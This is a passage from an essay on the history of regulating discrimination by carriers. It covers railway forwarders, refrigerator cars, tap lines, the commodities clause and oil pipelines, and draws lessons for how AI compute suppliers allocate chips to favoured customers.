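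The forwarder collects $195 and pays the railway $150, which leaves $45 for collection, loading, delivery and profit. Each shipper saves $4.50. A large competitor that fills its own car still pays only 50 cents per hundred pounds, but its advantage over the small shippers has fallen from 30 cents to 15. Competition between forwarders could narrow it further, though not below the cost of their work.

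A forwarder also needs enough customers. If only eight of the ten shippers turn up, it collects $156 and still owes $150, and the remaining $6 is unlikely to cover handling. With seven, it loses money even before handling costs.

### The forwarder decision of 1911

Around 1899, the railways of the north-eastern states adopted rules against forwarders. Carload rates there covered far more kinds of goods than in the South or West. Under the new rules, a carload rate applied only if the sender or recipient owned the goods. A forwarder had to declare the owner and contents of each package, and the railway billed each package as a separate shipment. The railways still carried forwarders' freight, but at the higher rate for separate shipments, which took away the forwarders' profit.

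The railways enforced these rules only now and then until 1907, when three of them charged the Export Shipping Company the higher rate on three cars from Chicago to New York. The company complained to the Commission, which struck down the rules in June 1908. It found that enforcing such a rule nationally "would bring disaster upon thousands of the smaller industries". It also found that railways could not in practice tell who owned the goods, so under the rule they would treat both owners and forwarders arbitrarily.

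A lower court blocked the Commission's order, but the Supreme Court restored it on 3 April 1911. Chief Justice White held that a railway could not decide whether to carry goods, or what to charge, based on who owned them. The legal test was the circumstances of carriage, which were the same whoever owned the furniture in the car. Railways could still set a carload rate, but they could not choose who could use it.

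The railways had argued that forwarders competed with them for small shipments and might discriminate among their own customers. White replied that accepting the second argument would let carriers discriminate in order to prevent discrimination. The victory came too late for the Export Shipping Company, which had gone bankrupt during the case.

The railways had also cited the Express Cases, which White's opinion does not discuss. The two decisions are compatible because the intermediaries wanted different things. Adams and Southern wanted reserved space and their own staff on the train, which railways had granted only by individual bargain. The forwarder wanted a service that the railway already sold to the public, at the published price. By then a statute was also in place, which Waite had said would be necessary. Together, the decisions gave an intermediary the right to be an ordinary customer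 but not a partner in running the facility.

A neocloud that asks to rent chips on a cloud's standard terms resembles the forwarder. One that asks to install its own equipment and staff in the cloud's data centre is closer to Adams. Most large contracts probably fall between the two. A supplier that wants to choose its intermediaries therefore has a reason to make every contract look special.

### What the forwarder owed its own customers

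Treating the forwarder as the shipper settled its position with the railway but did little to govern how it treated its own customers. Knapp had described how the forwarder and customer divided the savings as a private bargain. In my example, the forwarder could charge one furniture dealer 55 cents and another 75.

The Supreme Court also held, in *Great Northern Ry. Co. v. O'Connor* (1914), that a shipper whose forwarder ignored instructions about the class or value of the goods had a claim against the forwarder, not the railway. The Commission later declined to regulate forwarders because it considered them brokers that did not transport anything themselves.

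A railway could also reward one forwarder with money. In *Lehigh Valley R. Co. v. United States* (1917), the railway had paid George W. Sheldon and Company, a forwarder for importers, a varying percentage of the published rates and a salary of $5,000 a year for sending goods over its line. A trial court ordered the payments to stop. The Supreme Court agreed that Sheldon was legally the shipper, even though it might own none of the goods. The payments therefore looked like rebates to a shipper, and the railway could not excuse them as commissions to an outside agent.

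### The resale decision of 1976

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, took up a similar problem with private lines. A private line was a permanent connection between fixed places, which a business or government office rented at a flat rate. Large users could rent these lines in bulk at a discount. Carriers, including AT&T, the dominant telephone company, generally barred customers from reselling or sharing them, but made exceptions for users such as airlines, electric utilities and news services.

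In July 1976 the FCC found these restrictions unreasonable and discriminatory, and ordered carriers to allow unlimited resale and sharing. Resale meant buying a service and offering it to the public for profit. Sharing meant splitting the cost of a service among several users in proportion to their use, without profit. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in full in *American Telephone and Telegraph Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1978).

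The FCC expected resale to discourage discrimination and bring prices closer to costs, with less need for regulators to supervise carriers. If a carrier gives one customer a low price, that customer or a broker can buy more than it needs and sell the rest to people who would otherwise pay the high price. The carrier then has to accept the low price for much of its business or withdraw the discount.

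The FCC had no evidence from a pure resale broker of the kind it was about to allow. It relied on the experience of existing resellers and sharers, and on the railway forwarders. It also treated resellers as common carriers, so they had to serve customers on reasonable request, file their prices and avoid unreasonable discrimination. This dealt with the gap the forwarder cases had left. But in 1982 the FCC's *Policy and Rules Concerning Rates for Competitive Common Carrier Services* freed resellers of basic land-based services from filing tariffs, so outsiders could no longer compare a reseller's charges with a public schedule.

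AT&T's response suggests that the theory was right and that resale does spread discounts to other customers. Since 1961 it had sold private lines in bulk at a discount under a tariff called TELPAK, which it created to stop large customers from building their own microwave networks. In March 1977, before the resale order took effect, it filed to abolish TELPAK. According to the D.C. Circuit (1980), another federal appeal court, AT&T expected almost all users of voice lines to pay the bulk rate eventually, through sharing or resale. The court accepted that AT&T could end TELPAK without special permission, because customers could still get the same lines and would lose only the discount.

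Resale therefore threatened the difference between large and small customers' prices, but AT&T proposed to remove it by raising prices for large customers rather than lowering them for small ones. Railways had kept the carload rate through decades of forwarding, probably because a full car cost less to handle even when a forwarder had filled it. TELPAK customers used the same physical lines as ordinary customers, so AT&T had less reason to keep the discount once everyone could get it.

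### When capacity is scarce

Private lines suited resale because they often sat idle. A company that needed an instant connection at any hour paid for the line around the clock, so it lost little by letting someone else use it when it was idle. A developer that runs its chips day and night to train a model has to give up training time for every chip-hour it resells.

Scarcity also changes the resale price. In the earlier invented example, the supplier's posted price was $3.00 per chip-hour and Alder's secret price was $2.40. Suppose first that chips are plentiful and Alder can buy as many hours as it likes. It buys 5 million extra and sells them to Birch at $2.70. Alder makes $1.5 million, Birch saves $1.5 million, and the supplier receives $3 million less than if Birch had paid the posted price. The favour to Alder has become expensive for the supplier, as the FCC's theory predicts.

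Now suppose that the supplier has sold out and Birch's only alternative costs $4.80. Alder has no reason to resell at $2.70 when Birch would pay almost $4.80. At that price, Alder could make nearly $12 million on 5 million chip-hours, and Birch would be hardly better off. The right to resell lets Birch get chips from Alder, which helps if there are none elsewhere, but it does not get Birch the discount. It also makes the supplier's favour more valuable, because Alder can sell its allocation.

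Alder might also refuse to sell, because if it competes with Birch, a six-month lead could be worth more than $12 million. An independent broker would not have this motive, but a supplier that controls allocation can leave it with no chips to resell. Resale is more useful when a developer has finished training and still has to pay for capacity it no longer needs.

Some favours do not reach other buyers through resale, even when chips are plentiful. If the supplier pays Alder a fixed $3 million to "evaluate" its chips, Alder still pays $3.00 for each additional hour. It would lose money by reselling at $2.70, so Birch gets none of the benefit. Resale works best against discounts on each unit, and a supplier can get around it by paying a lump sum instead.

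### When a contract bars resale

A ban on transfer prevents customers from passing a discount on to others, which is why the FCC had to override the carriers' terms. The FCC could find those terms because the carriers published them in their tariffs. A similar clause in a private contract for computing power would be harder for a regulator or a competitor to find.

A seller can also prevent resale without forbidding it. The north-eastern railways accepted forwarders' goods but withheld the bulk rate, and Adams had to charge its customers a minimum price. A cloud provider could do the same by cancelling the discount on any capacity a customer resells, or by requiring its approval for each new user. A resale right needs to cover the price as well as the transfer, or the seller can set terms that make resale pointless.

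Some restrictions have better justifications. The American export rule on overseas data centres depends partly on who finally uses certain chips, so a supplier may need a reseller to identify its customers. The supplier would also learn from this which competitors the reseller is helping, much as the railways would have learned from their 1899 rules who was using forwarders. Sending the information to a regulator or an independent auditor instead would reduce this risk, though the supplier might still need some of it to meet its legal duties.

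Regulators have sometimes treated resale as a temporary safeguard. In the Federal Register (1999), the FCC said a later resale rule had much the same benefits as the 1976 order, but confirmed that the rule would expire after a set period. Noam, in *Will Universal Service and Common Carriage Survive the Telecommunications Act of 1996?*, predicted that competition would replace common carriage with private carriage, in which sellers choose their customers and negotiate terms. Under such contracts, Birch could not count on a resale right that depended on Alder's cooperation. An opt-in right would avoid this problem by letting Birch claim Alder's terms directly from the supplier, but Birch would first have to know those terms.

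## Private railway cars and factory-owned railways, 1887 to 1914

A supplier can also favour a customer by overpaying for something it buys from that customer. After 1887, some of the largest American shippers owned companies that railways paid to supply refrigerator cars, short stretches of track or grain elevators. The shippers still paid the full published freight rate, as the Elkins Act of 1903 required, but any overpayment to their companies was in effect a rebate.

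Most of these services were real. Fruit had to be kept on ice, and someone had to move loaded cars from the factory to the main line. Regulators therefore could not simply ban the payments, and had to work out how much of each one was a fair price for the service.

### The Armour refrigerator cars

Armour was a Chicago meat-packing business that also owned the largest fleet of refrigerator cars. Private companies had built such cars because the railways did not want to pay for experiments. It also made sense for the railways to keep hiring them, because demand was seasonal. The Southern Railway needed about 3,000 refrigerator cars for the Georgia peach crop, but only for about six weeks a year. A company that worked across the country could send the same cars to Georgia in June, Michigan in September and California in winter.

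Railways paid the owners of these cars by the mile, whether the cars were full or empty. The usual rate was three-quarters of a cent, rising to one cent across much of the West. Railways paid one another 20 cents a day for ordinary freight cars. Payment by the mile rewarded speed, and Armour insisted on fast trains and on getting its cars back without waiting for a return load. Refrigerator cars in the beef trade averaged 135 miles a day, while the main railways' own freight cars averaged 25. At three-quarters of a cent a mile, a refrigerator car in that trade earned about $1.01 a day, five times the payment for an ordinary car, and cost about the same to build. The railway also paid for running the fast trains and returning the empty cars.

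An 1890 investigation of 250 private cattle cars running between Chicago and New York showed how generous payment by the mile could be. The cars had cost $156,500. In two years they earned $205,583 and cost $34,050 to repair and manage, so the owners recovered their whole investment plus $15,032. A normal return on the cars would have been a fair price for their use, and anything above it worked as a rebate if the owner was also the shipper.

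In 1894 a group of railways tried to cut the rate they paid owners of oil tank cars to half a cent a mile. Standard Oil's car company threatened to give all its traffic to a line that kept the old rate. One did, and the others gave in. They reduced the payments for cattle cars but not for tank or refrigerator cars. This suggests that the payments depended more on the owner's bargaining power than on the cost of the cars.

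### Exclusive contracts and the price of ice

By 1904 Armour had bought several competing railway-car companies, and the Interstate Commerce Commission believed that no other company could move the Michigan fruit crop. Armour supplied fruit cars only to railways that signed exclusive contracts. The Pere Marquette Railroad, which needed about 1,000 cars each autumn for Michigan fruit, signed one. Growers on its line then had to use Armour's cars and pay Armour's charge for ice.

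| Carload | Charge for ice before the contract, or on another railway | Armour's charge under an exclusive contract |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan fruit to Boston | $20 in 1898 | $55 in 1904 |
| Fruit from Mattawan, Michigan, to Duluth | $7.50 in 1902 | $45 by 1904 |
| Pineapples to Cincinnati | $12.50 from New Orleans | $45 from Mobile |
| Michigan peaches to Boston, 1905 | $13.13 on the Michigan Central | $45 on the Pere Marquette |

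The peach shipments are the best comparison because the two carloads left stations about 20 miles apart in the same year, at the same freight rate. The Michigan Central had recently left its own contract with Armour and was supplying ice at $2.50 a ton, which it said was cost, while Armour's charge came to $9 a ton. Differences in route could explain some of the gap in the pineapple comparison, though Mobile was the closer port.

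Armour both carried and sold fruit. When it shipped its own peaches, any overcharge for ice went to a company in the same group. When a competitor shipped peaches over the Pere Marquette, Armour collected about $32 more than the Michigan Central would have charged. This resembles the drawback of 1872, except that Armour did supply the car and the ice. Armour's contracts also required railways to telegraph any information its agents requested, so it could learn where a competitor's apples were going and get a carload there sooner.

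A former Armour clerk, H. J. Streychmans, told the Commission in 1905 that ice for a carload from southern California to Boston cost about $38 and the listed charge was $120. Favoured shippers paid the $120 but got $62 back, so their ice cost them $58. In a 1906 case about California oranges, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that car companies had taken part in a wider system of rebates, and that one fruit growers' exchange had received more than $174,000 from it in four years. *Shippers in grip of private cars* (1904), a press report of a Commission hearing, described attempts by Armour's car company to destroy the credit of shippers who resisted the charges.

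The car companies argued that icing was a private service, separate from transport, so the law of 1887 did not cover it. If they were right, a railway could charge every grower the same freight rate while the charge for ice determined which growers could compete.

### Railways a mile long

A manufacturer could get a similar payment by turning its factory sidings into a railway company. In 1902 the owners of the largest salt producer in Hutchinson, Kansas, set up the Hutchinson and Arkansas River Railroad. It had no engines or cars, and its track, about a mile long, had cost some $8,000 to build. The main railways agreed to give it 25 per cent of their rates on bulk salt to the Missouri River, up to 50 cents a ton. A quarter of the $2.40 rate to Omaha would have been 60 cents, so it got the maximum of 50 cents on each ton sent there. Within a few months it had received about $15,000.

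The payment was large enough to determine who sold the salt. An independent producer named Barton needed $2.50 a ton to renew a contract with the meat packer Swift. The large producer won the contract by offering $2.10. Another independent, the Matthews mill, had paid for its own siding and hoped to get $1 a car for it, but the railway refused.

International Harvester, formed in 1902 from several makers of farm machinery, owned the Illinois Northern Railroad, which had 17 miles of track in the grounds of the company's Chicago works and moved cars about four miles on average. Until the end of 1903, the railroad received a flat switching charge of $1 to $3.50 for each car it moved. In January 1904, almost all the railways running west agreed to give it 20 per cent of the through rate, the price of the whole journey, up to a limit of 20 per cent of the rate to the Missouri River. That limit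 was $12 on an ordinary car carrying 20,000 pounds.

If $12 was 20 per cent of the through rate, the full rate was $60 a car. International Harvester paid this like any other shipper, but its own railway then received $12 of it. Even if the switching was worth $3.50, the other $8.50 was a disguised rebate of about 14 per cent. If the switching was worth only $1, the rebate was $11, or about 18 per cent. The Commission also arrived at a minimum of $8.50 a car, and complained that the law set no limit on the practice.

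Railway officers defended these payments by saying that the railway where a journey began customarily received about a quarter of the through rate. Another railway president denied that this custom existed, and said a fair allowance for switching might be 1 or 2 per cent. Even if it did exist, the custom would not have justified every payment, because the steel industry's private railway in Chicago also received a share on coke from Pennsylvania, which had started its journey on another company's line.

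### What the Hepburn Act changed

Congress responded with the Hepburn Act of 1906. The Act defined transportation to include refrigeration, icing, storage, grain elevation and similar services, regardless of who owned the equipment or what private contract covered it. A railway had to provide these services on reasonable request and list its terminal charges separately in its tariff. Justice Holmes quoted the provisions on services in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Diffenbaugh* (1911), a case about grain elevators.

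The Act also allowed a railway to pay no more than a just and reasonable amount for any service or equipment that the owner of the goods provided "directly or indirectly". The Commission could set the maximum after a complaint and, from 1910, on its own initiative. The word "indirectly" mattered because Armour and International Harvester worked through separate companies.

The Pere Marquette could still hire Armour's cars after this, but icing was now legally part of the railway's service. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that a railway had the right as well as the duty to supply all the ice needed for refrigeration on the journey. A shipper could still do icing that counted as preparing the fruit for the journey, which depended on the circumstances. The ruling let a railway keep a large shipper out of the ice business, but also let it stop a small one from saving money by bringing its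 own ice.

### Peavey's grain elevators

Peavey & Company was a grain dealer that also ran elevators, the buildings used to unload, store and reload grain. The Union Pacific Railroad collected grain in the West and handed most of it to other railways at the Missouri River. It wanted its own cars back quickly during the harvest, so in 1899 it arranged for Peavey to build an elevator at Council Bluffs, across the river from Omaha, and transfer grain to other railways' cars. The railroad agreed to pay Peavey up to 1¼ cents per hundred pounds for the first ten years, on Peavey's own grain as well as other people's. Shippers paid nothing extra for the transfer.

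The Commission approved the arrangement in 1904. In 1907 it cut the payment to ¾ cent per hundred pounds, its estimate of the actual cost, because it considered any profit a rebate. This reduced the payment on a car carrying 60,000 pounds from $7.50 to $4.50. In June 1908 the Commission banned all payment on Peavey's own grain if Peavey had cleaned, mixed, weighed or inspected it in the elevator. Judge Sanborn pointed out in *F. H. Peavey & Co. v. Union Pac. R.* (1910) that the Commission had until then repeatedly accepted that railways could pay elevator owners for this work.

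The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1911 but kept the limit of ¾ cent. Holmes reasoned that Congress had expected railways to pay shippers for services and had required only that the price be reasonable. He wrote that the law "does not attempt to equalize fortune, opportunities, or abilities", so it did not matter that Peavey could improve its grain while transferring it.

Justice McKenna dissented, joined by Justice Hughes. He thought that moving grain was the railway's business and improving it was the dealer's, so the railway should not pay for a process that let Peavey do both at once. The argument has some merit, because a dealer without an elevator would have to pay for a separate handling. Holmes himself inferred that Peavey would rather work for ¾ cent, which left no profit, than give up the business, which suggests the work was worth more to Peavey than the fee. But a complete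 ban on payment would have made Peavey transfer the railway's freight for nothing. The arrangement was also less of a favour to one dealer because the Union Pacific had offered the same payment to every elevator in Omaha, Council Bluffs and Kansas City since 1906.

### The lumber railways

The largest group of shipper-owned railways served sawmills in the South. These "tap lines" carried logs to the mill and lumber from the mill to the main railways, or trunk lines. The Interstate Commerce Commission's 1912 report, *Tap Line Case*, found that trunk lines competed for lumber by offering larger allowances, and that the lumber companies were in effect selling their traffic.

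Some of the arrangements looked absurd. The statement of facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Tap Line Cases* (1914) describes four tap lines in Louisiana. One moved some of its owner's lumber about 25 feet to a trunk line, which paid it between 1½ and 5½ cents per hundred pounds, or up to $27.50 for a 50,000-pound carload. Another served a mill that stood within 300 feet of a trunk line and had once connected to it directly. After that track was removed, the tap line carried the lumber three-quarters of a mile and collected an allowance. However, the line with the 25-foot haul also brought logs to the mill from many miles away without charge, so its allowance may have covered more than the last 25 feet.

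The Commission ruled that the four tap lines were common carriers when they served outsiders but part of the factory when they served their owners. It ordered the trunk lines to stop paying them for hauling their owners' lumber. Outsiders supplied very little of the traffic, and on one line the owners provided over 99 per cent of the freight.

The Supreme Court rejected this division. Justice Day (1914) held in *The Tap Line Cases* that a railway was a common carrier if the public had a right to demand its service, however few people used that right. Louisiana treated the four lines as public railways and let them take land by compulsory purchase. Congress had also exempted lumber when it stopped railways from carrying goods they produced themselves. A railway was therefore not a sham just because a shipper owned it.

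Day also thought the Commission's order would treat the owners unfairly. The trunk lines charged the same rate from every mill in the district. Suppose that rate was 25 cents per hundred pounds and the tap line's part of the journey cost 2 cents. An outsider on the tap line would pay 25 cents for the whole journey, while the owner would pay the trunk line 25 cents and cover the tap line's 2 cents itself. In *United States v. Butler County Railroad Company* (1914), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise held that common ownership did not justify a different rate on the same kind of traffic.

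But Day accepted that some of the allowances were abusive. He said the Commission could reduce them until each tap line received "just compensation only for what it actually does". The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *O'Keefe v. United States* (1916) that the Commission could set a maximum allowance.

### Is the service real, and is the price fair?

Under these rules, a regulator had to decide whether the shipper's company did real work and whether the railway paid more than the work was worth. The salt producer's railway did very little, since it had no engines. The Illinois Northern and Peavey both did real work, but the Illinois Northern was paid too much for it, while the Court accepted Peavey's price of ¾ cent.

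To decide what the work was worth, the Commission needed something to compare it with. For International Harvester, it used the old switching charge. The Illinois Glass Company's railway in Alton received up to $17.10 a car from the main railways but charged the glass company only $1.50 for the same switching. Where a company has no earlier price and no other customer, the regulator has to estimate costs, as the Commission did for Peavey.

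In the invented computing example, the supplier paid Alder $3 million to evaluate its chips. A regulator could check what the supplier paid other customers for similar evaluations, whether the supplier's engineers used the results, and how the fee was calculated. If the fee rises with the number of chips Alder rents but the evaluation takes the same work, it is probably a discount. The railways' percentage payments to the Illinois Northern had the same problem, because they often rose when freight travelled farther beyond Chicago, even though the Illinois Northern carried it no farther.

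The test limits only what a supplier pays a customer it has already chosen to hire. The Commission could have cut the salt producer's 50 cents a ton to a fair amount, but the Matthews mill would still have received nothing for its siding. To compete on equal terms, Matthews also needed a right to the same arrangement.

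## Railway coal and oil pipelines, 1906 to 1941

Some railways mined and sold coal as well as carrying it, and oil companies owned most of the large pipelines. These owners were therefore customers of their own facilities. They could charge everyone, themselves included, the same published rate and still have an advantage, because their own payments came back to them. Congress tried to end this double role for railways in 1906 but left it in place for oil pipelines. In 1941 the government settled for a limit on the dividends that pipelines paid to their owners.

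### Paying the published rate to oneself

In an invented example, a ton of coal costs $1.00 at the mine and sells for $2.30 at the port. The railway's published rate for the journey is $1.50, but carrying the coal costs it only 70 cents. An independent dealer spends $2.50 and loses 20 cents on each ton. The railway's own coal department shows the same loss, but the $1.50 it pays for carriage goes to the railway, so the company as a whole spends $1.70 and makes 60 cents.

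If the railway raises its rate to $2.00, the dealer's loss grows to 70 cents a ton. The railway still makes 60 cents a ton, because the rate it charges itself only moves money between its own departments.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a case of this kind in 1906. For years, the Chesapeake & Ohio Railway had bought and resold nearly all the coal mined along its line, treating whatever was left of the sale price after other costs as its freight charge. In 1896 it agreed to sell another railway, the New Haven, up to 2 million tons over five years at $2.75 a ton, delivered in New England. In 1895 West Virginia had banned railways from trading in coal, so the Chesapeake & Ohio bought the coal through people who signed the contracts in their own names.

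Strikes later left the Chesapeake & Ohio about 60,000 tons short of what it owed the New Haven, which claimed $103,000 in damages. In 1903 the New Haven agreed to drop the claim if it got the missing coal at the old price of $2.75 a ton. By then, the coal and the sea freight from Virginia came to $2.47 a ton, which left 28 cents for the rail journey. The published rail rate was $1.45, so a dealer who paid it and had the same other costs would have needed $3.92 a ton to break even.

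The Interstate Commerce Commission sued, relying partly on the Elkins Act of 1903. The Chesapeake & Ohio replied that it had charged itself the full rate and had lost money only as a coal dealer. Justice White rejected this defence because it would let any railway escape its published rates by buying the goods it carried, and give a monopoly to the people it chose to buy from and sell to. He held that the sale price had to cover the cost of the coal, the cost of delivery and the published freight rate at the time of each delivery, whatever the railway had intended when it signed the contract.

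White also explained why the railway had not published a lower rate for coal. Competing railways would have matched it, and coal would have become cheap to ship compared with other goods in the same class. The railway official Wicker had given a similar reason for preferring secret discounts.

The ruling stopped a railway from underselling dealers who paid its published freight rate, but the railway could still set that rate too high. In the invented example, the railway would have to charge at least $2.50 at the port, a price at which the dealer would break even and the railway would make 80 cents a ton. If the published rate were $2.00, the lowest lawful price would be $3.00. The dealer would still make nothing, and the railway would make $1.30 on every ton it could sell. Preventing this required a limit on the freight rate.

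White also left an exception for railways whose legal rights to mine and sell coal dated from before 1887. The Commission had earlier decided that these railways could continue if their freight rates were reasonable, and White accepted that decision for identical cases until Congress changed the law.

### The commodities clause

Congress passed the Hepburn Act in June 1906. From 1 May 1908, its commodities clause barred a railway from carrying between states any goods it had produced, owned, or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in. The clause exempted timber and any goods the railway needed for its own operations.

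The main target was anthracite, a hard coal from Pennsylvania. Producers distributed about 61 million tons of it in 1905, according to figures that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909). The railways in that case carried about four-fifths of it. They or their subsidiaries had mined 70 to 75 per cent of that share, or more than half of all the anthracite sold.

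The government argued that these railways had to sell their mines and their shares in mining companies. The Court read the law much more narrowly, holding that a railway could not carry coal that it owned, had a legal interest in, or had mined and not sold in good faith before the journey. But owning shares in a genuine mining company did not give the railway a legal interest in that company's coal.

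White, who again wrote the opinion, gave two main reasons. First, the government's reading raised serious doubts about whether Congress had the power to pass such a law, and a court should avoid those doubts if the law's wording allowed another meaning. Second, one house of Congress had voted down an amendment that would have covered coal owned by a company in which the railway held shares.

The narrow reading left the original incentive almost intact. If the railway in the example moved its coal business into a company it owned outright, the new company would pay the railway $1.50 a ton in freight. The railway would no longer own the coal, but a high freight rate would still cost it nothing and would still hurt independent dealers.

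### The Lackawanna's coal company

The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad (the Lackawanna) mined about 7 million tons of coal a year and bought another 1.5 million from mines along its line. To keep this business, it set up a separate company in 1909 to own the coal during the journey. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad Company* (1915) describes how it did this.

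The new coal company issued $6.8 million of shares at $50 each. The railway offered its shareholders one coal share for every four railway shares they held, and 99 per cent of them accepted. They paid from a cash dividend of $13.6 million that the railway had already declared. A holder of four railway shares received $100, of which $50 paid for the coal share. The railway's vice-president became president of the coal company, the railway's sales agents became the coal company's agents, and the two businesses shared offices in New York.

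The railway then wrote a contract for the coal company to sign. The railway sold its coal to the company at the mine, so it gave up ownership just before carrying the coal. For the more valuable sizes, it received 65 per cent of that day's New York price. The coal company could not buy from anyone else without the railway's written consent, yet the railway could deliver as much or as little as it liked. The coal company also had to keep supplying the railway's existing customers, even if some of those sales lost money.

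The coal company paid about $14 million in freight in 1910, at the same rates as other shippers, and got no special favours in transport. It had its own accounts and bank deposits, and its profits went to its own shareholders. The trial court found this enough, reasoning that the railway had an interest in the price of the coal but not in the coal itself, and that it could not raise the freight rate at will because the Commission controlled it.

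The Supreme Court reversed this decision on 21 June 1915. Justice Lamar objected to the contract, which let the railway control coal that it had supposedly sold. He did not object to the railway founding the company or to the two having the same shareholders. Under the 65 per cent formula, the railway received $3.25 when coal sold for $5.00 in New York and $3.90 when it sold for $6.00. The railway could push the price up by delivering less, and the coal company could not make up the shortage elsewhere.

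The Lackawanna controlled only about a tenth of the country's anthracite, so it probably could not have moved the New York price much alone. The ban on buying elsewhere may have mattered more, because it stopped a company with millions of dollars in capital from bidding against the railway for the 1.5 million tons that other mines along the line produced. Lamar thought this broke antitrust law as well as the commodities clause.

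The companies replied that the contract had done no harm. Nobody had shown that the railway had withheld coal or raised prices, and the coal company had bought more than 300,000 tons from others in the first ten months of 1913. Lamar answered that the contract's validity depended on its terms. The government could therefore prove its case from the contract, without showing how the arrangement had affected coal prices.

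### What makes a buyer independent

Lamar wrote that the railway could go on mining and carrying coal only if it gave up all interest in the coal before the journey and all control over the buyer. It could sell all its coal to one company and hold that company to reasonable terms of payment. But the buyer had to be free to buy "when, where and from whom it pleases" and to compete actively with the railway. The two should not share officers or offices, and should avoid any appearance of acting together.

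In *United States of America vs. The Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad Company* (1915), the final decree of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey stopped the railway and the coal company from carrying out their contract and barred the railway from carrying coal sold under that contract. The decree did not order anyone to sell shares, so the same people could still own both companies. They would have had less reason than independent owners to make the coal company fight the railway over prices, since money lost by one company would go to the other.

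Lamar's test would be useful for judging whether Cedar, the neocloud in the invented computing example, was independent of its supplier. Cedar could pay the supplier's posted price and keep separate accounts, but it would not be independent if the supplier alone decided how many chips Cedar got, barred it from buying from competitors, or made it keep serving Alder at a loss. An inspector could find any of these terms in the contract. The test would work less well if Cedar's shareholders also owned the supplier and Cedar favoured Alder without being told to.

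### Pipelines that bought the oil first

The Hepburn Act declared interstate oil pipelines to be common carriers, but its commodities clause applied only to railways. *Petroleum Pipeline Rates and Competition* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that an oil company could therefore keep sending its own oil through its own pipeline. Congress did not impose on pipelines the kind of structural separation that some people now propose for cloud providers.

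Small refiners could not easily build their own pipelines. A 36-inch pipeline costs about three and a half times as much to build as a 12-inch one but carries 17 times as much oil, so building it costs only about a fifth as much per barrel of capacity. Refiners could ship by rail instead, but GAO put rail rates at about five times pipeline rates.

Standard Oil controlled the only practical route for oil between the fields east of California and the Atlantic. As the U.S. Supreme Court described in the *Pipe Line Cases* (1914), the company refused to carry a producer's oil unless the producer first sold the oil to Standard, largely on Standard's terms. This let Standard control the oilfields without owning them. It also meant that Standard owned all the oil in its pipes, so it could say that it carried no one else's goods and was therefore not a carrier.

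Standard also changed where its common-carrier pipelines ended. Its New York and Pennsylvania companies were common carriers under state law and had extended their lines to refineries in New Jersey and Maryland. After the Hepburn Act, Standard took over those extensions itself. The common-carrier lines now ended at small places with no market and no equipment except Standard's, so an outsider who sent oil that far would have had little choice but to deal with Standard.

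When the Commission ordered the pipeline companies to file their rates, they challenged the order and won in a lower court. Justice Holmes reversed most of that decision. He held that the companies already carried everybody's oil and merely forced the owners to sell it to them first, so Congress could make them common carriers in form as well. They were free to close their pipelines, but if they carried oil, they had to stop requiring the owners to sell it. The gap between the public lines and the refineries did not change his view.

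Holmes made an exception for the Uncle Sam Oil Company, which used its pipeline only to bring oil from its own wells in Oklahoma to its refinery in Kansas. He compared this to a man pumping a pail of water from his well to his house. Chief Justice White agreed with the result but thought the company was plainly transporting oil. In his view, it was exempt because forcing a purely private business to serve the public would take its property without compensation.

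Justice McKenna dissented. He argued that in earlier cases the owners of grain elevators and similar businesses had chosen to serve the public, and the law had then regulated how they did it. These pipeline owners had never offered to carry other people's oil, and he knew of no case in which the law had forced an owner to start serving the public. Holmes's answer depended on Standard having bought oil from so many producers, so it would be weaker against a company that built a facility only for itself, as the Uncle Sam exception shows.

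In 1939 the U.S. Supreme Court kept the distinction between the two kinds of company. It ruled that a company that bought oil from producers at their wells and piped it to its own refineries was a common carrier, even though it used all the oil itself.

### Shipments too large for small producers

A common carrier had to accept other people's oil, but it could set a minimum shipment. Crude oil pipelines at one time commonly required at least 100,000 barrels. A producer whose wells yielded 500 barrels a day would have needed 200 days to collect that much, and somewhere to store it. Small producers could have pooled their oil, as the customers of freight forwarders pooled their furniture, but they would have needed large tanks, which usually belonged to the pipeline's owners or to other large shippers.

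Pipeline operators have a legitimate reason to set some minimum shipment size, because neighbouring batches mix and the operator has to switch valves between them. In GAO's example, a 36-inch pipeline moves 50,000 barrels an hour, so a batch of 1,000 barrels passes in 72 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 barrels would take 12 minutes and 100,000 would take two hours. The operator needs more than 72 seconds, but it is hard to see why it would need two hours.

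In the 1940s the Commission decided that a minimum above 10,000 barrels for crude oil, or 25,000 for refined products, was unreasonable. The producer in the example would then have needed 20 days instead of 200. But the Commission applied these limits only to the pipelines involved in those cases, and in the late 1970s GAO still found 13 pipelines with higher minimums, which officials could not explain.

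GAO recorded other complaints that it did not try to verify. Owners could route a pipeline several miles from a competitor's plant, or build it just large enough for their own needs. When a pipeline was full, some operators divided the space according to past shipments, which favoured established customers. Others divided it according to current requests, and some shippers then requested space for more oil than they had. A supplier dividing scarce chips would also have to choose between past purchases and current requests as the basis for allocation.

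### When a dividend pays back the tariff

Even a small refiner that got its oil into the pipeline on the published terms would pay more than the pipeline's owner once dividends are counted. Suppose a pipeline carries 10 million barrels a year and costs $2 million to run. Its owner, a large refiner, ships 8 million barrels, and an independent refiner ships the other 2 million. Both pay the same tariff, but the pipeline company pays its whole profit to the owner as a dividend.

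| | Tariff of 50 cents | Tariff of 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner pays in tariffs | $4.0 million | $6.4 million |
| Independent pays in tariffs | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Owner receives as a dividend | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Owner's net payment per barrel | 12.5 cents | 5 cents |
| Independent's payment per barrel | 50 cents | 80 cents |

When the tariff rises, the pipeline owner's net cost falls, because it gets back its own extra payment and also collects the independent's. The money it earns on the independent's oil works much like the drawbacks of 1872. Any customer that owns shares in its supplier likewise recovers part of what it and its rivals pay, in proportion to its stake.

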